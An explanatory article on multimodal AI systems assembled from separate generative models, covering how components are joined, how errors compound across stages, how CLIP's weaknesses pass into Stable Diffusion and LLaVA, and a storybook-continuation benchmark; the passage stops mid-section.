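# Multimodal AI systems assembled from different developers' generative models

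## How separate generative models are joined into one system

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new material of the same kind, such as text, images, speech, music or video. Each kind of data is called a modality. Many products that handle several modalities contain several models, often from different companies. An app might use one company's model to transcribe a spoken question, another's to write the answer and a third's to illustrate it. Each trained model in such a product is a component. A supplier is an organisation that makes and provides a component, and an integrator is one that joins components into a product and offers it to users. One company can be both a supplier and an integrator.

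Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*, trace most current generators to two designs. The first is the transformer, which weighs how much each part of a sequence matters to every other part. Language models use it to predict text piece by piece. The second is the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise and makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a description. A language model outputs words, but a diffusion model takes in lists of numbers that represent the description, so joining them requires a way to pass the request from one to the other. The interface is whatever passes between two components, whether plain text, a structured message or a list of numbers, and the choice of interface determines much of what the joined system can do.

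### Why integrators combine models

The plainest reason to join existing models is to save money. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system to answer questions about photographs by connecting an existing image model to an existing language model. They left both models unchanged and trained only a small piece between them. Their largest system had 12.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that are set in training), of which they trained about 108 million, or under 1%. Training took less than nine days on one machine with 16 graphics processors. On a standard set of questions about images, the system scored 65.0%, compared with 56.3% for Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter system whose developers had trained 10.2 billion parameters.

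Joining models also gives small organisations abilities they could not train themselves. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. Its developer takes a language model from one organisation and adapts it with data from two hospitals. Each participant does the part it is good at, and Hopkins and colleagues regard this division of labour as a sign of a maturing industry.

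Using separate components could also let developers replace one part of a system at a time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, asked whether developers would have to train a completely new model every time they wanted to add video or voice. With separate components, they would not. In *BLIP-2*, a stronger image model or a stronger language model improved the whole system, but the component connecting the two is fitted to them and has to be retrained when either is replaced. The integrator also doesn't always choose when a component changes. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a supplier's update can break the products built on its model, and that the integrator may be unable to undo the damage itself.

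### Four ways of joining

The simplest arrangement is a cascade, in which components run in a fixed order and each works on the output of the one before. For example, a speech recogniser transcribes a caller's question, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The components exchange ordinary text, and an integrator needs only an API (application programming interface), through which its software sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers. Anything that words don't capture is lost, so a plain transcript of a question may be the same whether the caller was angry or joking.

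A trained connector is a small layer that translates one model's internal numbers into a form another model can read. Its input usually comes from an encoder, a model that turns text, an image or sound into such numbers. In *BLIP-2*, the connector lets a language model answer questions about a photograph. One of the encoders that Li and colleagues used describes an image with 257 lists of 1,024 numbers each, and the connector reduces these to 32 lists of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. Li and colleagues first trained the connector on pairs of images and captions to pick out the visual information that matters for the text. Then they attached it to the language model and trained it until its output worked like a preface to the user's words. The encoder and the language model stayed frozen throughout, meaning that training did not change their weights. LLaVA, an early image-reading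 chatbot, also uses a trained connector.

Connectors can also pass information from a language model to an image generator. In *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries*, Pan, Shukla and colleagues (2025) joined a frozen language model that could already read images to a diffusion model, so that the diffusion model could draw on the language model's knowledge. Asked for the flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park lies, the system draws the American flag. They trained it on 25 million captioned images. A small test version, with the diffusion model also frozen, scored 0.56 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions. This was only slightly below the 0.58 it scored when the language model was retrained instead of frozen. However, the connector in this version was large relative to the language model, with 316 million parameters compared with half a billion.

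A connector can also become too specialized in its first training task. *WeMMU* (2025) describes connectors of this type that were first trained to reconstruct images. When given a picture and an instruction to edit it, the system ignored the instruction and reproduced the picture.

Training a connector requires passing corrections back through the frozen models, which an ordinary API does not allow. The integrator therefore needs the models' weights, so it must either have made the models itself or use ones whose suppliers offer the weights for download.

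In the third arrangement, a language model called an orchestrator splits a request into tasks, decides at run time which models to use, and sends each task to one of them. For example, when a user supplies a photograph and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, the orchestrator calls a pose detector and then an image generator. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write each call as a structured message so that ordinary software could read it and act on it. The message has four fields: the task's name, an identifying number, the numbers of any tasks that must finish first, and the inputs. In the example above, the second message contains a placeholder, which the software replaces with the pose detector's output once it is available. Like a cascade, this arrangement needs only API access to the models.

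Merging dispenses with the interface. Suppose one developer has adapted a language model to images and another has adapted the same language model to sound. Reza, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *SSAM*, combine the two into one model that takes images and sound together, with no further training. If W₀ stands for the weights of the original language model and Wᵢ for the language-related weights of an adapted version, the change that adaptation made is

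Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀.

Averaging these changes works poorly because they cancel where one version raised a weight and another lowered it. Reza and colleagues instead find the 128 directions of change in each layer that are strongest across all the versions, and discard the part of each Δᵢ that lies outside them. They add up what remains, scale the sum, and add it to W₀. They leave the separate image and sound encoders unchanged. On four datasets, the merged model did better than earlier merging methods and better than models trained jointly on all the modalities. The method requires every version to have the same architecture and descend from the same W₀, so it cannot merge two companies' language models that were trained from different starting points.

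| Way of joining | What passes between components | What the integrator needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Plain text | An API for each component | Almost any software developer |
| Trained connector | Lists of numbers | Weights of the models, paired data, some training | Model makers, and groups with a modest training budget and downloadable weights |
| Orchestrator | Structured messages and files | APIs, and a language model that keeps to a format | Almost any software developer |
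| Merged weights | Nothing between the merged parts, which become one set of weights | Weights of models with a common ancestor | Anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them |

A product can mix these. An orchestrator may well call a component that itself contains a connector, and the integrator need not know it.

### Native multimodal models

The alternative is a native multimodal model, a single model trained to handle several modalities without calling separate generators. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts designs by how deeply the modalities mix. In late fusion, developers attach already trained encoders to a frozen language model. This is the connector design, which the paper does not count as native. In mid-fusion, separate encoders still feed into the main language model (the backbone), which does most of the interpreting and is built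 to process the modalities jointly. In early fusion, one network handles all modalities from the start as entries in a single sequence.

Rho-1, which Reka released as a research preview in October 2026, is at the far end of that scale. It has 19 billion parameters, and Reka trained it from scratch on text, images, video and robot actions. In *Rho-1* (2026), Reka objects that in joined systems every hand-off adds delay and every specialist receives a narrow request without the rest of the conversation. Reka has a rival design to promote, but both objections follow from how cascades and orchestrators work. Shared training may also bring gains. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026) trained models from scratch on text and visual material together and found that the two kinds of data helped each other.

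Building a native multimodal model means training a large model on every modality at once, which most integrators cannot do. Native models have also not replaced specialised ones, even where one company has both. Google DeepMind's page for *Gemini Omni*, a model meant to create "anything from anything", also lists separate models for video (Veo) and music (Lyria).

The line between natively multimodal models and systems assembled from separate models is blurry. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni natively on more than 100 million hours of audiovisual material, but The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* describes two parts inside the model, a "thinker" that interprets the input and writes text and a "talker" that produces speech. For questions of responsibility, this division matters less than the fact that one company trained both parts.

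### The systems of 2023 and the essay of 2024

In March 2023, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia built Visual ChatGPT by connecting ChatGPT, which could not then read or draw images, to 22 visual models. ChatGPT received only text. The software saved each uploaded image under a unique file name and added a line to the conversation saying that a file with that name had been uploaded. To turn a photograph of a yellow flower into a cartoon of a red one, ChatGPT called a model that estimates depth, then one that draws from a depth map, then one that changes style. Each result got a file name recording the operation and the file it came from. Wu and colleagues knew that a language model might make up file names or the contents of pictures, so they wrote instructions into the prompt to discourage this.

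HuggingGPT appeared the same month and drew on a much larger set of models, the ones developers share on Hugging Face, a public website. The descriptions of all those models would not fit into a prompt, so HuggingGPT kept only models of the right type, ranked them by number of downloads as a proxy for quality, and had ChatGPT choose from the top of the list.

Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term for such arrangements, "compound AI system", to a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. The post argued that better results were coming increasingly from systems of several parts and less from language models on their own. Its definition, which the software company Databricks repeats in *Compound AI Systems*, covers any system that tackles AI tasks by combining several interacting components. That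 includes a chatbot with a document search attached, so multimodal systems are only one kind of compound system. The 2023 systems are now obsolete because leading chatbots read images directly, but the pattern of a language model calling specialist models is still in use.

### How errors add up across stages

Suppose a cascade has three stages, each right 95% of the time. If errors strike independently, if nothing repairs them, and if one error anywhere spoils the result, the whole is right

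0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

of the time, or about 86%. One request in seven fails, although every part looks excellent. Engineers have long used this rule for machines whose parts must all work, and the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* attaches the same condition of independence to it. *CornViT* (2026) applies it to a system that sorts corn kernels by purity, shape and orientation. The stages classify images and generate nothing, but the arithmetic is the same: accuracies of 93.8%, 94.1% and 91.1% multiply to about 80%. That figure is an estimate, and *CornViT* leaves an end-to-end test, one of the assembled system on the whole task, for later work.

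Errors in different stages are seldom independent. A noisy recording, for example, may cause the speech recogniser to fail and also leave the language model with little usable input. Suppose each of three stages fails on 5% of requests, and any failure makes the output wrong. The system is right 95% of the time if all three stages fail on the same requests, and 85% of the time if their failures never coincide. Independent failures would give about 86%, which is close to the worst case.

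That holds only if each stage is 95% accurate inside the system. Component tests typically use clean inputs, but in a product the second stage gets whatever the first stage produced. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of papers, reports error rates from the multi-step process used to build it. In one path, the later, judging step had an error rate of 31% after clean earlier output and 47% after imperfect output. Most of its errors still arose on clean input, because imperfect input was rare. In the three-stage example, if slightly untidy inputs lower the accuracy of the second and third stages to 90%, the result is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, well below the supposed floor.

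Repair pushes the other way. Let a later stage correct a share r of the first stage's errors, without adding new ones. The whole is then right

(0.95 + 0.05r) × 0.95 × 0.95

of the time: 88% if it catches half of them, 90% if it catches all. An integrator can build in a check for the purpose. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me the Answer*, do so in a system that finds items on a screen full of charts. Before the second stage searches inside a chart, another model checks whether the first stage picked the right one, and if not, the system tries the next candidate.

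Whether a later stage can repair an earlier stage's error depends heavily on what it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split arithmetic problems among four language-model stages and planted a wrong number in the first. With one of their models, when each stage received only its predecessor's message, the pipeline kept 37% of the accuracy it had without the fault. When the second stage also received the original problem, the pipeline kept 76%, and giving the problem to the later stages as well didn't help further. Without the fault, the message-only pipeline solved 57% of the problems, compared with 83% for a single call to the same model.

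These problems were in text, so every stage could read them. In a multimodal cascade, the original may be a recording, which a text-only language model cannot process, so the simple repair of passing along the original is not always possible.

The multiplication also leaves out who owns the stages. If three companies supply them, the integrator may be unable to inspect or retrain any of them, and a supplier can change one overnight. The cases that follow therefore cover how joining models affects capability, responsibility and oversight. Capability means which tasks an assembled system does better or worse than a native model or than its own parts. Responsibility means who answers for a wrong or harmful output, given that these supply chains blur the duties of everyone in them, as Hopkins and colleagues argue. Oversight means what suppliers, users and regulators can find out about a product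 whose parts they may not be able to name.

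## Image generators and image-reading chatbots built on another lab's encoder

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, and LLaVA, an image-reading chatbot from 2023, each contain half of CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI, one for text and one for images. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder, and LLaVA uses the image encoder. *oboro* (2025), a paper about a later image generator, reports that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. The training made the vectors (lists of numbers) for an image and its caption more similar, and those for mismatched images and captions less similar. In both systems the interface is a set of vectors, which a person can't read the way they could read a transcript passed along a cascade.

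### How a prompt steers each denoising step

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) developed the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder, a model that compresses and restores images, first turns the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion model then denoises this grid instead of the picture itself, which saves computing. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group that led the first version, each side of the grid is an eighth as long as the picture's, and each cell holds four numbers, while a pixel holds three. A picture 512 pixels square thus shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

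At every step, the network that estimates the noise has to take account of the prompt. It does so in cross-attention layers, which compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where

Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y), V = W_V · τ(y).

Here y is the prompt and τ is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into one vector for each word or piece of a word. The partly denoised picture at step t is z_t, and φ(z_t) is the network's internal description of it, with one vector for each location. W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and every cross-attention layer has its own. W_Q turns each location's vector into a query. W_K turns each word's vector into a key, which determines how strongly the word matches a location, and W_V turns it into a value, which is the information the word contributes there.

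Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pairing of a location with a word. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax then turns each location's scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the words "a", "red" and "cube" score 0, 1 and 2 at one location, the softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, giving weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Multiplying by V gives that location a blend of the words' values, in which "cube" counts most and "red" counts less. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly describes the output as combinations of text vectors weighted by their correlation with the image features. The queries change from step to step as the picture takes shape, but τ(y) stays the same.

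There is also a way to turn the prompt's influence up. For 10% of the training examples, the developers of version 1.3 left the prompt out, so the network also learned to estimate noise without one. When drawing, the system makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

estimate = ε(no prompt) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)],

where ε is the network's noise estimate and s is a number that the user can set. The example code on the model card sets it to 7.5.

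Rombach and colleagues had trained the text encoder and the diffusion network together. For Stable Diffusion, the developers took CLIP's text encoder as OpenAI had released it and kept it frozen, a choice they credit to the paper on Imagen, an earlier Google generator. They report that the first version took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, none of which went into training the encoder. Freezing the encoder also limits the diffusion network, which receives the prompt only as τ(y). Two prompts with exactly the same τ(y) would also have the same keys and values, and no amount of further training could make the network draw them differently.

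In the model card, CompVis lists several weaknesses of the finished system. The system couldn't render legible text, did poorly on requests such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", and worked worse in languages other than English. CompVis attributes the language problem to the English captions in the training data. It gives no cause for the other two, but later developers tried to fix both by changing the encoder.

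### What changed for users when the encoder changed

In November 2022 Stability AI, which had taken over development, released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a new text encoder. The company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* identifies the encoder as OpenCLIP, which LAION, an organisation that publishes open training data, developed with Stability AI's support. OpenCLIP does the same job as OpenAI's CLIP but was trained on different data and produces different vectors, so version 2 also came with newly trained diffusion models.

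Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 noticed the difference immediately. Many had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, to prompts for fantasy pictures, and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the phrase no longer gave the result they wanted. Willison, in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, found that many old tricks had stopped working but that negative prompts, which list what a picture should not contain, worked extremely well. Some users suspected that Stability AI had deleted artists from the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied this and attributed the change to the encoder, saying that OpenAI's data had contained many artists and celebrities and LAION's did not.

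If that is right, Stability AI had been shipping an ability it had never decided to include. Mostaque also said OpenAI's training data for CLIP was unknown, so the company could not have looked up which artists the encoder had learned. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits also played a part, though Mostaque was reportedly reluctant to discuss this.

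Stability AI also filtered adult images out of the data for version 2, and in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) the company acknowledged that the filter had drastically cut the number of people in the dataset. Version 2.1, released within weeks, still used OpenCLIP, as Stability AI's description of that model confirms, but looser filtering, more data and more training made many of the old prompts work again. Some of what users had lost could therefore be recovered without changing the encoder. Mostaque's explanation fits the artists' names well, but settling the question would have required a test that changed only the encoder.

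The next versions added encoders instead of replacing them. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with two encoders and a denoising network three times larger than before. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, has three encoders, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*: one from OpenAI's CLIP family, one from OpenCLIP, and T5-XXL, a text-to-text language model from Google. *oboro* reports that T5 handles spatial relations, and text that should appear in the picture, better than CLIP does. Its example is a red cube on top of a blue sphere, a request that CompVis had said the first version handled poorly. FLUX.1, the generator from Black Forest Labs that X's chatbot Grok later used, also combines T5 with CLIP, according to *oboro*.

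Stable Diffusion 3 also changed how the prompt enters the network. In cross-attention, information from the text updates the image representation, but the text representation doesn't change. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3* describes a design that has separate weights for text and image but joins the two sequences for the attention step, so that information flows both ways. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper behind the model, reports that this design clearly outperformed a comparable one with cross-attention.

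The paper also compares the generations on GenEval, the test of whether pictures match their descriptions. The scores here are the overall result and two of its parts, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Position" covers requests about where objects are relative to each other, and "colour attribution" covers requests to give each of two objects its own colour.

| Generator | Text encoders | Overall | Position | Colour attribution |
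|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| SDXL | Two encoders | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, largest version | CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Two experiments in the same paper suggest that the encoders don't explain the rise. In one, people compared pictures the finished model made with and without T5. They preferred the version without T5 50% of the time for looks, 46% for following the prompt and 38% for written text, where 50% would mean no difference. T5 mattered mainly for lettering and for long, detailed prompts.

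The removal test probably understates what T5 contributed, because the model had also been trained to generate images without it. During training, the developers switched off each encoder 46.3% of the time. If they did so independently, all three were off together in about 10% of cases (0.463³), which matches the share of examples without a prompt in version 1.3. A model trained from the start with CLIP alone might have turned out worse, or might have made better use of CLIP.

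The other experiment changed only the captions. People who caption web images tend to name the main subject and omit the background and layout. The developers used CogVLM, an off-the-shelf model that describes pictures, to write new captions for half of the training data. Scores for colour attribution rose from about 12% to 25%, and scores for position rose from 6.5% to 18%. So part of what looked like a failure to understand prompts came from training captions that didn't say where objects were.

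Stable Diffusion 3 also depends on CogVLM, an outside supplier's model that generated some of its training captions. No part of CogVLM is in the finished generator, so a list of the generator's components would not show this dependence. The developers kept half of the original captions because a generator trained only on CogVLM's descriptions might lose the ability to depict concepts that CogVLM couldn't recognize.

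*oboro* reports that newer image generators often supplement CLIP with a larger language model, either T5 or Google's Gemma. The flag-drawing system by Pan and colleagues goes further and uses a full language model, which makes the integrator more dependent on that model's supplier. The supplier's training then determines how the system represents a prompt's words, as it did with CLIP, and also what the system treats as true about the world, including which flag it treats as correct.

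### How LLaVA learned to read pictures

LLaVA sends information the other way, from image to text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a chatbot model adapted from Meta's Llama. The encoder, ViT-L/14, cuts an image into squares 14 pixels wide and produces a vector for each, so a picture 224 pixels square yields 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. A single matrix W then converts them:

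H_v = W · Z_v,

where Z_v stands for CLIP's vectors and H_v for the converted ones. The converted vectors have the same length as the vectors that represent words inside Vicuna, and Vicuna processes them as if they were part of the conversation. This connector is much simpler than the one in *BLIP-2*. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could retrain it quickly while they experimented with the data.

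They trained the system in two stages, and the image encoder stayed frozen in both.

| Stage | CLIP image encoder | Matrix W | Vicuna | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fitting the connector | Frozen | Trained | Frozen | 595,000 images with captions, used once |
| 2. Learning to converse | Frozen | Trained | Trained | 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, used three times |

In the first stage, the system received images with requests to describe them briefly, and learned to produce their captions. Training changed only W, which had to learn to convert CLIP's vectors into a form Vicuna could use. The second stage trained the system to converse about images, using 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning. All the training ran on eight graphics processors.

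A text-only version of GPT-4, also an OpenAI model, wrote that second set of data without seeing the images. Liu and colleagues gave it several captions for each image and a list of the objects in it with their coordinates, and asked it to write questions and answers as though it were looking at the scene. For a photograph of people loading luggage into a car, it wrote a question about what challenge they faced and answered that they had to fit all the luggage in. GPT-4 could only guess at or omit details missing from the captions and coordinates, such as which way a person was facing. LLaVA therefore depended on OpenAI models for both its image encoder and most of its training in discussing images.

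Later models reused this recipe. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, has a two-layer connector, a newer Vicuna and a CLIP encoder for images 336 pixels square, and its second training stage uses 665,000 examples. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) trains LLaVA-1.5 to describe what two pictures have in common and how they differ. The resulting model can then label more pairs to produce further training data. If CLIP gives two different pictures nearly the same vectors, the model may well miss the difference, and models trained on its labels may learn to miss it too. *ViCA* (February 2026), a design for image-reading models that need less computation, still uses LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, training data and two-stage procedure.

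### Pictures that CLIP confuses

Neither of LLaVA's training stages changes the CLIP encoder, so training can't correct its flaws. If CLIP drops a detail from a picture, neither the projection matrix W nor Vicuna can recover it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested whether this happens in practice by searching for pictures that CLIP encodes similarly but people see as different.

To find visual differences that CLIP misses, the researchers compared it with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without any text. They took images from two large collections and computed the similarity of each pair's vectors under both encoders, on a measure where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They kept pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP and below 0.6 with DINOv2, then looked for the differences CLIP had missed and wrote simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left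 or right. The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions with two options each. A chatbot gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which would mean getting both questions right in about 92% of pairs if their errors were independent. In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. The original LLaVA got 5.5%. Of the chatbots tested, only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than random guessing.

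Confusion between the pictures would produce a score this far below chance. A chatbot that can't tell the two dogs apart and gives the same answer for both is always right about one and wrong about the other, so it gets no credit. Guessing does better because a guesser sometimes gives different answers. LLaVA's 5.5% is therefore stronger evidence of confused images than a score of 25% would have been.

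The researchers also checked that the wording of the questions did not explain GPT-4V's low score. Swapping the order of the two options raised the score from 38.7% to 40.3%, and labelling the options with numbers instead of letters lowered it to 37.3%.

The test uses only pictures that were chosen because CLIP confuses them, so these figures don't estimate how often a chatbot misreads an ordinary photograph. They also date from late 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced the commercial chatbots in the test. The results still matter because they raise the question of what caused the errors.

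### How much of the error came from the encoder

*Eyes Wide Shut?* offers evidence that the flaw is inherited. It compares CLIP's scores with each chatbot's on nine kinds of question, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and text in the picture. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, another chatbot built on a CLIP-type encoder. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

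These correlations are weaker evidence of inherited flaws than they look. Google's Bard and Gemini had correlations with CLIP of 0.79 and 0.72, as high as InstructBLIP's, although Google had not said that either contained CLIP. The researchers suggest that these products suffer from CLIP's limits too. But some kinds of question may be hard for every image model, in which case the scores would correlate even if the models shared no component. The correlations also rest on only nine kinds of question. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.71 from nine points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

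The researchers got better evidence by rebuilding LLaVA with a mixture of vectors from two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and keeping the rest of the training the same. When three-quarters of the mixture came from DINOv2, the score on the confusing pairs rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, the scores were 13.4% and 68.5. DINOv2 preserves more visual detail, but it was not trained to relate pictures to words, and Vicuna had more trouble using its vectors.

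Feeding in both sets of vectors side by side, without blending them, avoided most of that loss. The original LLaVA's score on the confusing pairs rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it kept its ability to follow instructions. LLaVA-1.5 improved less, from 24.7% to 31.3%, and did slightly worse on several general tests. Raising the image resolution alone, from 224 to 336 pixels, only improved the original LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 6.0%.

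So the encoder was a cause of the errors, but the same results show that it was not the only one. At 336 pixels, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, though both used a CLIP image encoder. The better connector, newer Vicuna and additional data together raised the score by almost 19 points, more than any change of encoder did. CLIP's vectors must therefore have contained at least some of the details that the first LLaVA missed. Vectors with a similarity of 0.95 still differ slightly, and a better-trained system can learn to detect those differences. This is encouraging for integrators, because they can retrain the connector and the language model.

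Newer encoders of the same type helped only partly. The researchers tested ten CLIP-type models on a simpler task, matching two captions to two pictures, with 15 pairs for each of the nine kinds of detail. OpenAI's original got 19.3% of the pairs right and the best newer model 39.3%. Size did not reliably predict the score, since a model with 5 billion parameters got 33.3%, less than some with under a billion. The newer models did much better on colour and on the state of objects, such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind. The researchers considered the other seven kinds, including orientation and counting, unsolved by every model they tested.

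Developers of native multimodal models can train the image encoder together with the rest of the system, so errors the system makes in conversation can correct how it encodes images. This removes an obstacle that LLaVA faced, since a frozen encoder can't learn from such errors because its weights don't change during training. How much visual detail a jointly trained model keeps depends on whether its training examples include questions about details such as which way a dog is facing.

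### One supplier's error in many products

CLIP's text encoder also has weaknesses, and Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, traced them to products built on CLIP. They searched two collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP encodes alike although their meanings differ, using another text model to judge meaning. They then gave GPT-4 lists of the 150 worst pairs from a collection and asked what the pairs had in common. GPT-4 named 14 general weaknesses, such as ignoring negation, numbers or the difference between "a few" and "many". It then wrote new pairs of sentences to test each weakness.

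The researchers used 100 of the new pairs as prompts for four image generators: the commercial generator Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion. For comparison, they used 100 pairs that GPT-4 had written after seeing random sentences. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which set a prompt came from. At least one picture was wrong in 80% of the pairs aimed at CLIP's weaknesses, compared with 20% of the comparison pairs. Video and 3D generators showed the same weaknesses. A request for a wind turbine at rest produced a video of one turning, and a request for four chairs produced a 3D scene with eight.

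Two sentences with similar CLIP vectors can still produce different pictures. CLIP similarity is usually measured by comparing one summary vector per sentence, but Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's output before it is reduced to a summary, with a vector for each piece of text. Among pairs at the similarity threshold the researchers chose, 65% led to a wrong picture.

Sharing CLIP does not explain all of these failures either. When the researchers tried 27 of their prompts on DeepFloyd, which reads prompts with T5, about 71% failed. About 69% failed on DALL-E 3, which uses OpenAI's own encoder. The prompts were chosen to illustrate the paper, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 80%. But they show that two encoders with different designs can fail on the same prompts, and the researchers suspect similar gaps in the training data. Negation may be hard for all of these encoders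 because captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. A search for T5's own failures gave clearer evidence that generators inherit weaknesses from their encoders. Prompts with ambiguous pronouns misled DeepFloyd but not a version of Stable Diffusion that uses CLIP.

Shared failures matter most to someone who uses one product to check another. Suppose two generators each fail on 5% of requests. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of requests. If all the failures come from a shared encoder, both fail on the full 5%, twenty times as often, and the second generator is no help as a backup. Overlapping failures are harmful in this case, although they help inside a single cascade.

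Sharing an encoder can also make tests less sensitive to errors. The CLIP score, a common automatic measure of whether a picture matches its prompt, compares CLIP's vectors for the two. Stable Diffusion 3's developers used it, along with a measure of image quality, to choose among 61 ways of training. If CLIP can't distinguish a few books from many, a generator that draws too many loses little on this score. The developers also used human raters and the GenEval benchmark. Han and colleagues note more generally that an evaluator can miss a generator's errors, and that gains on a score used for tuning need to be confirmed by another method.

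Fixing a flaw in CLIP would not automatically fix the products built on it, because their developers hold their own copies of its weights. Those copies also protect them from a supplier's sudden update. An improved encoder would produce different vectors, and most of the models built on the old one would need retraining, as Tong, Jones and Steinhardt point out. They argue that components likely to end up in many systems should be tested more rigorously before they are deployed.

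## One illustrated, spoken story page made by several models or by one

Stable Diffusion and LLaVA pass vectors between their parts, but an integrator with only API access usually has to pass text instead. In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared systems joined by text with native multimodal models on a single task, continuing a children's storybook. In their benchmark, Omni-StoryBench, each system receives one page and has to generate the next, which consists of a picture, a narration and a line of speech by one of the characters.

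### From one page to the next

One of the test's 900 page turns comes from the book *They Are Not Baby Fish*. On the current page, a girl named Fitri comes home from school hungry and asks what her mother has made. Each system receives this page's picture and narration, some facts about the book and its characters, and a description of what the next page should contain. Fitri should be excited, standing by the table and pointing at a plate of crispy flakes. Her mother should be calm, guiding Fitri to her chair and asking her to change her clothes. The scene should also include a red checkered tablecloth and a wall map of Indonesia.

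In an orchestrated system, the backbone reads all of this and writes the next narration, a prompt for an image generator, and instructions for a speech synthesiser. It writes them in a structured format, as ChatGPT did in HuggingGPT. The image generator and the synthesiser never receive each other's output. In the real book, Fitri shouts "Wow ... it's crispy flakes. They smell good!", and the target speech is a happy female voice at normal speed and pitch.

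The book's character list describes Fitri's personality (curious, enthusiastic and impulsive) but not her appearance. Her face, her clothes and the illustrator's style appear only in the picture. An image generator that receives only text can match them only as closely as the backbone's text describes them.

Hyeon and colleagues tested 32 configurations in three groups. Eighteen are fully orchestrated, 12 with a large backbone and six with a small one of 4 billion parameters. Ten are partly orchestrated, meaning the main model produces two of the three outputs and an outside component produces the third. The other four are native. The outside image generators are FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext from Black Forest Labs and Nitro-T from the chip maker AMD. The speech synthesisers are Parler-large from Hugging Face and VoxCPM2 from OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group.

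Each configuration's total is the average of seven scores:

Total = (10B + 10C + 10M + J_text + J_image + J_speech + J_page) / 7.

The first three scores are automatic and run from 0 to 1. B measures how close the narration is in meaning to the book's own, C is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the generated picture and the real one, and M is the share of four speech attributes (emotion, speed, pitch and apparent gender) that match the target. The J scores rate the narration, the picture, the speech and the page as a whole from 1 to 10, with three language models judging each. For GPT-5.4 with FLUX.1-Kontext and VoxCPM2, the seven terms are 8.82, 7.72, 5.66, 9.39, 6.50, 6.99 and 8.91, and the total is their average, 7.71.

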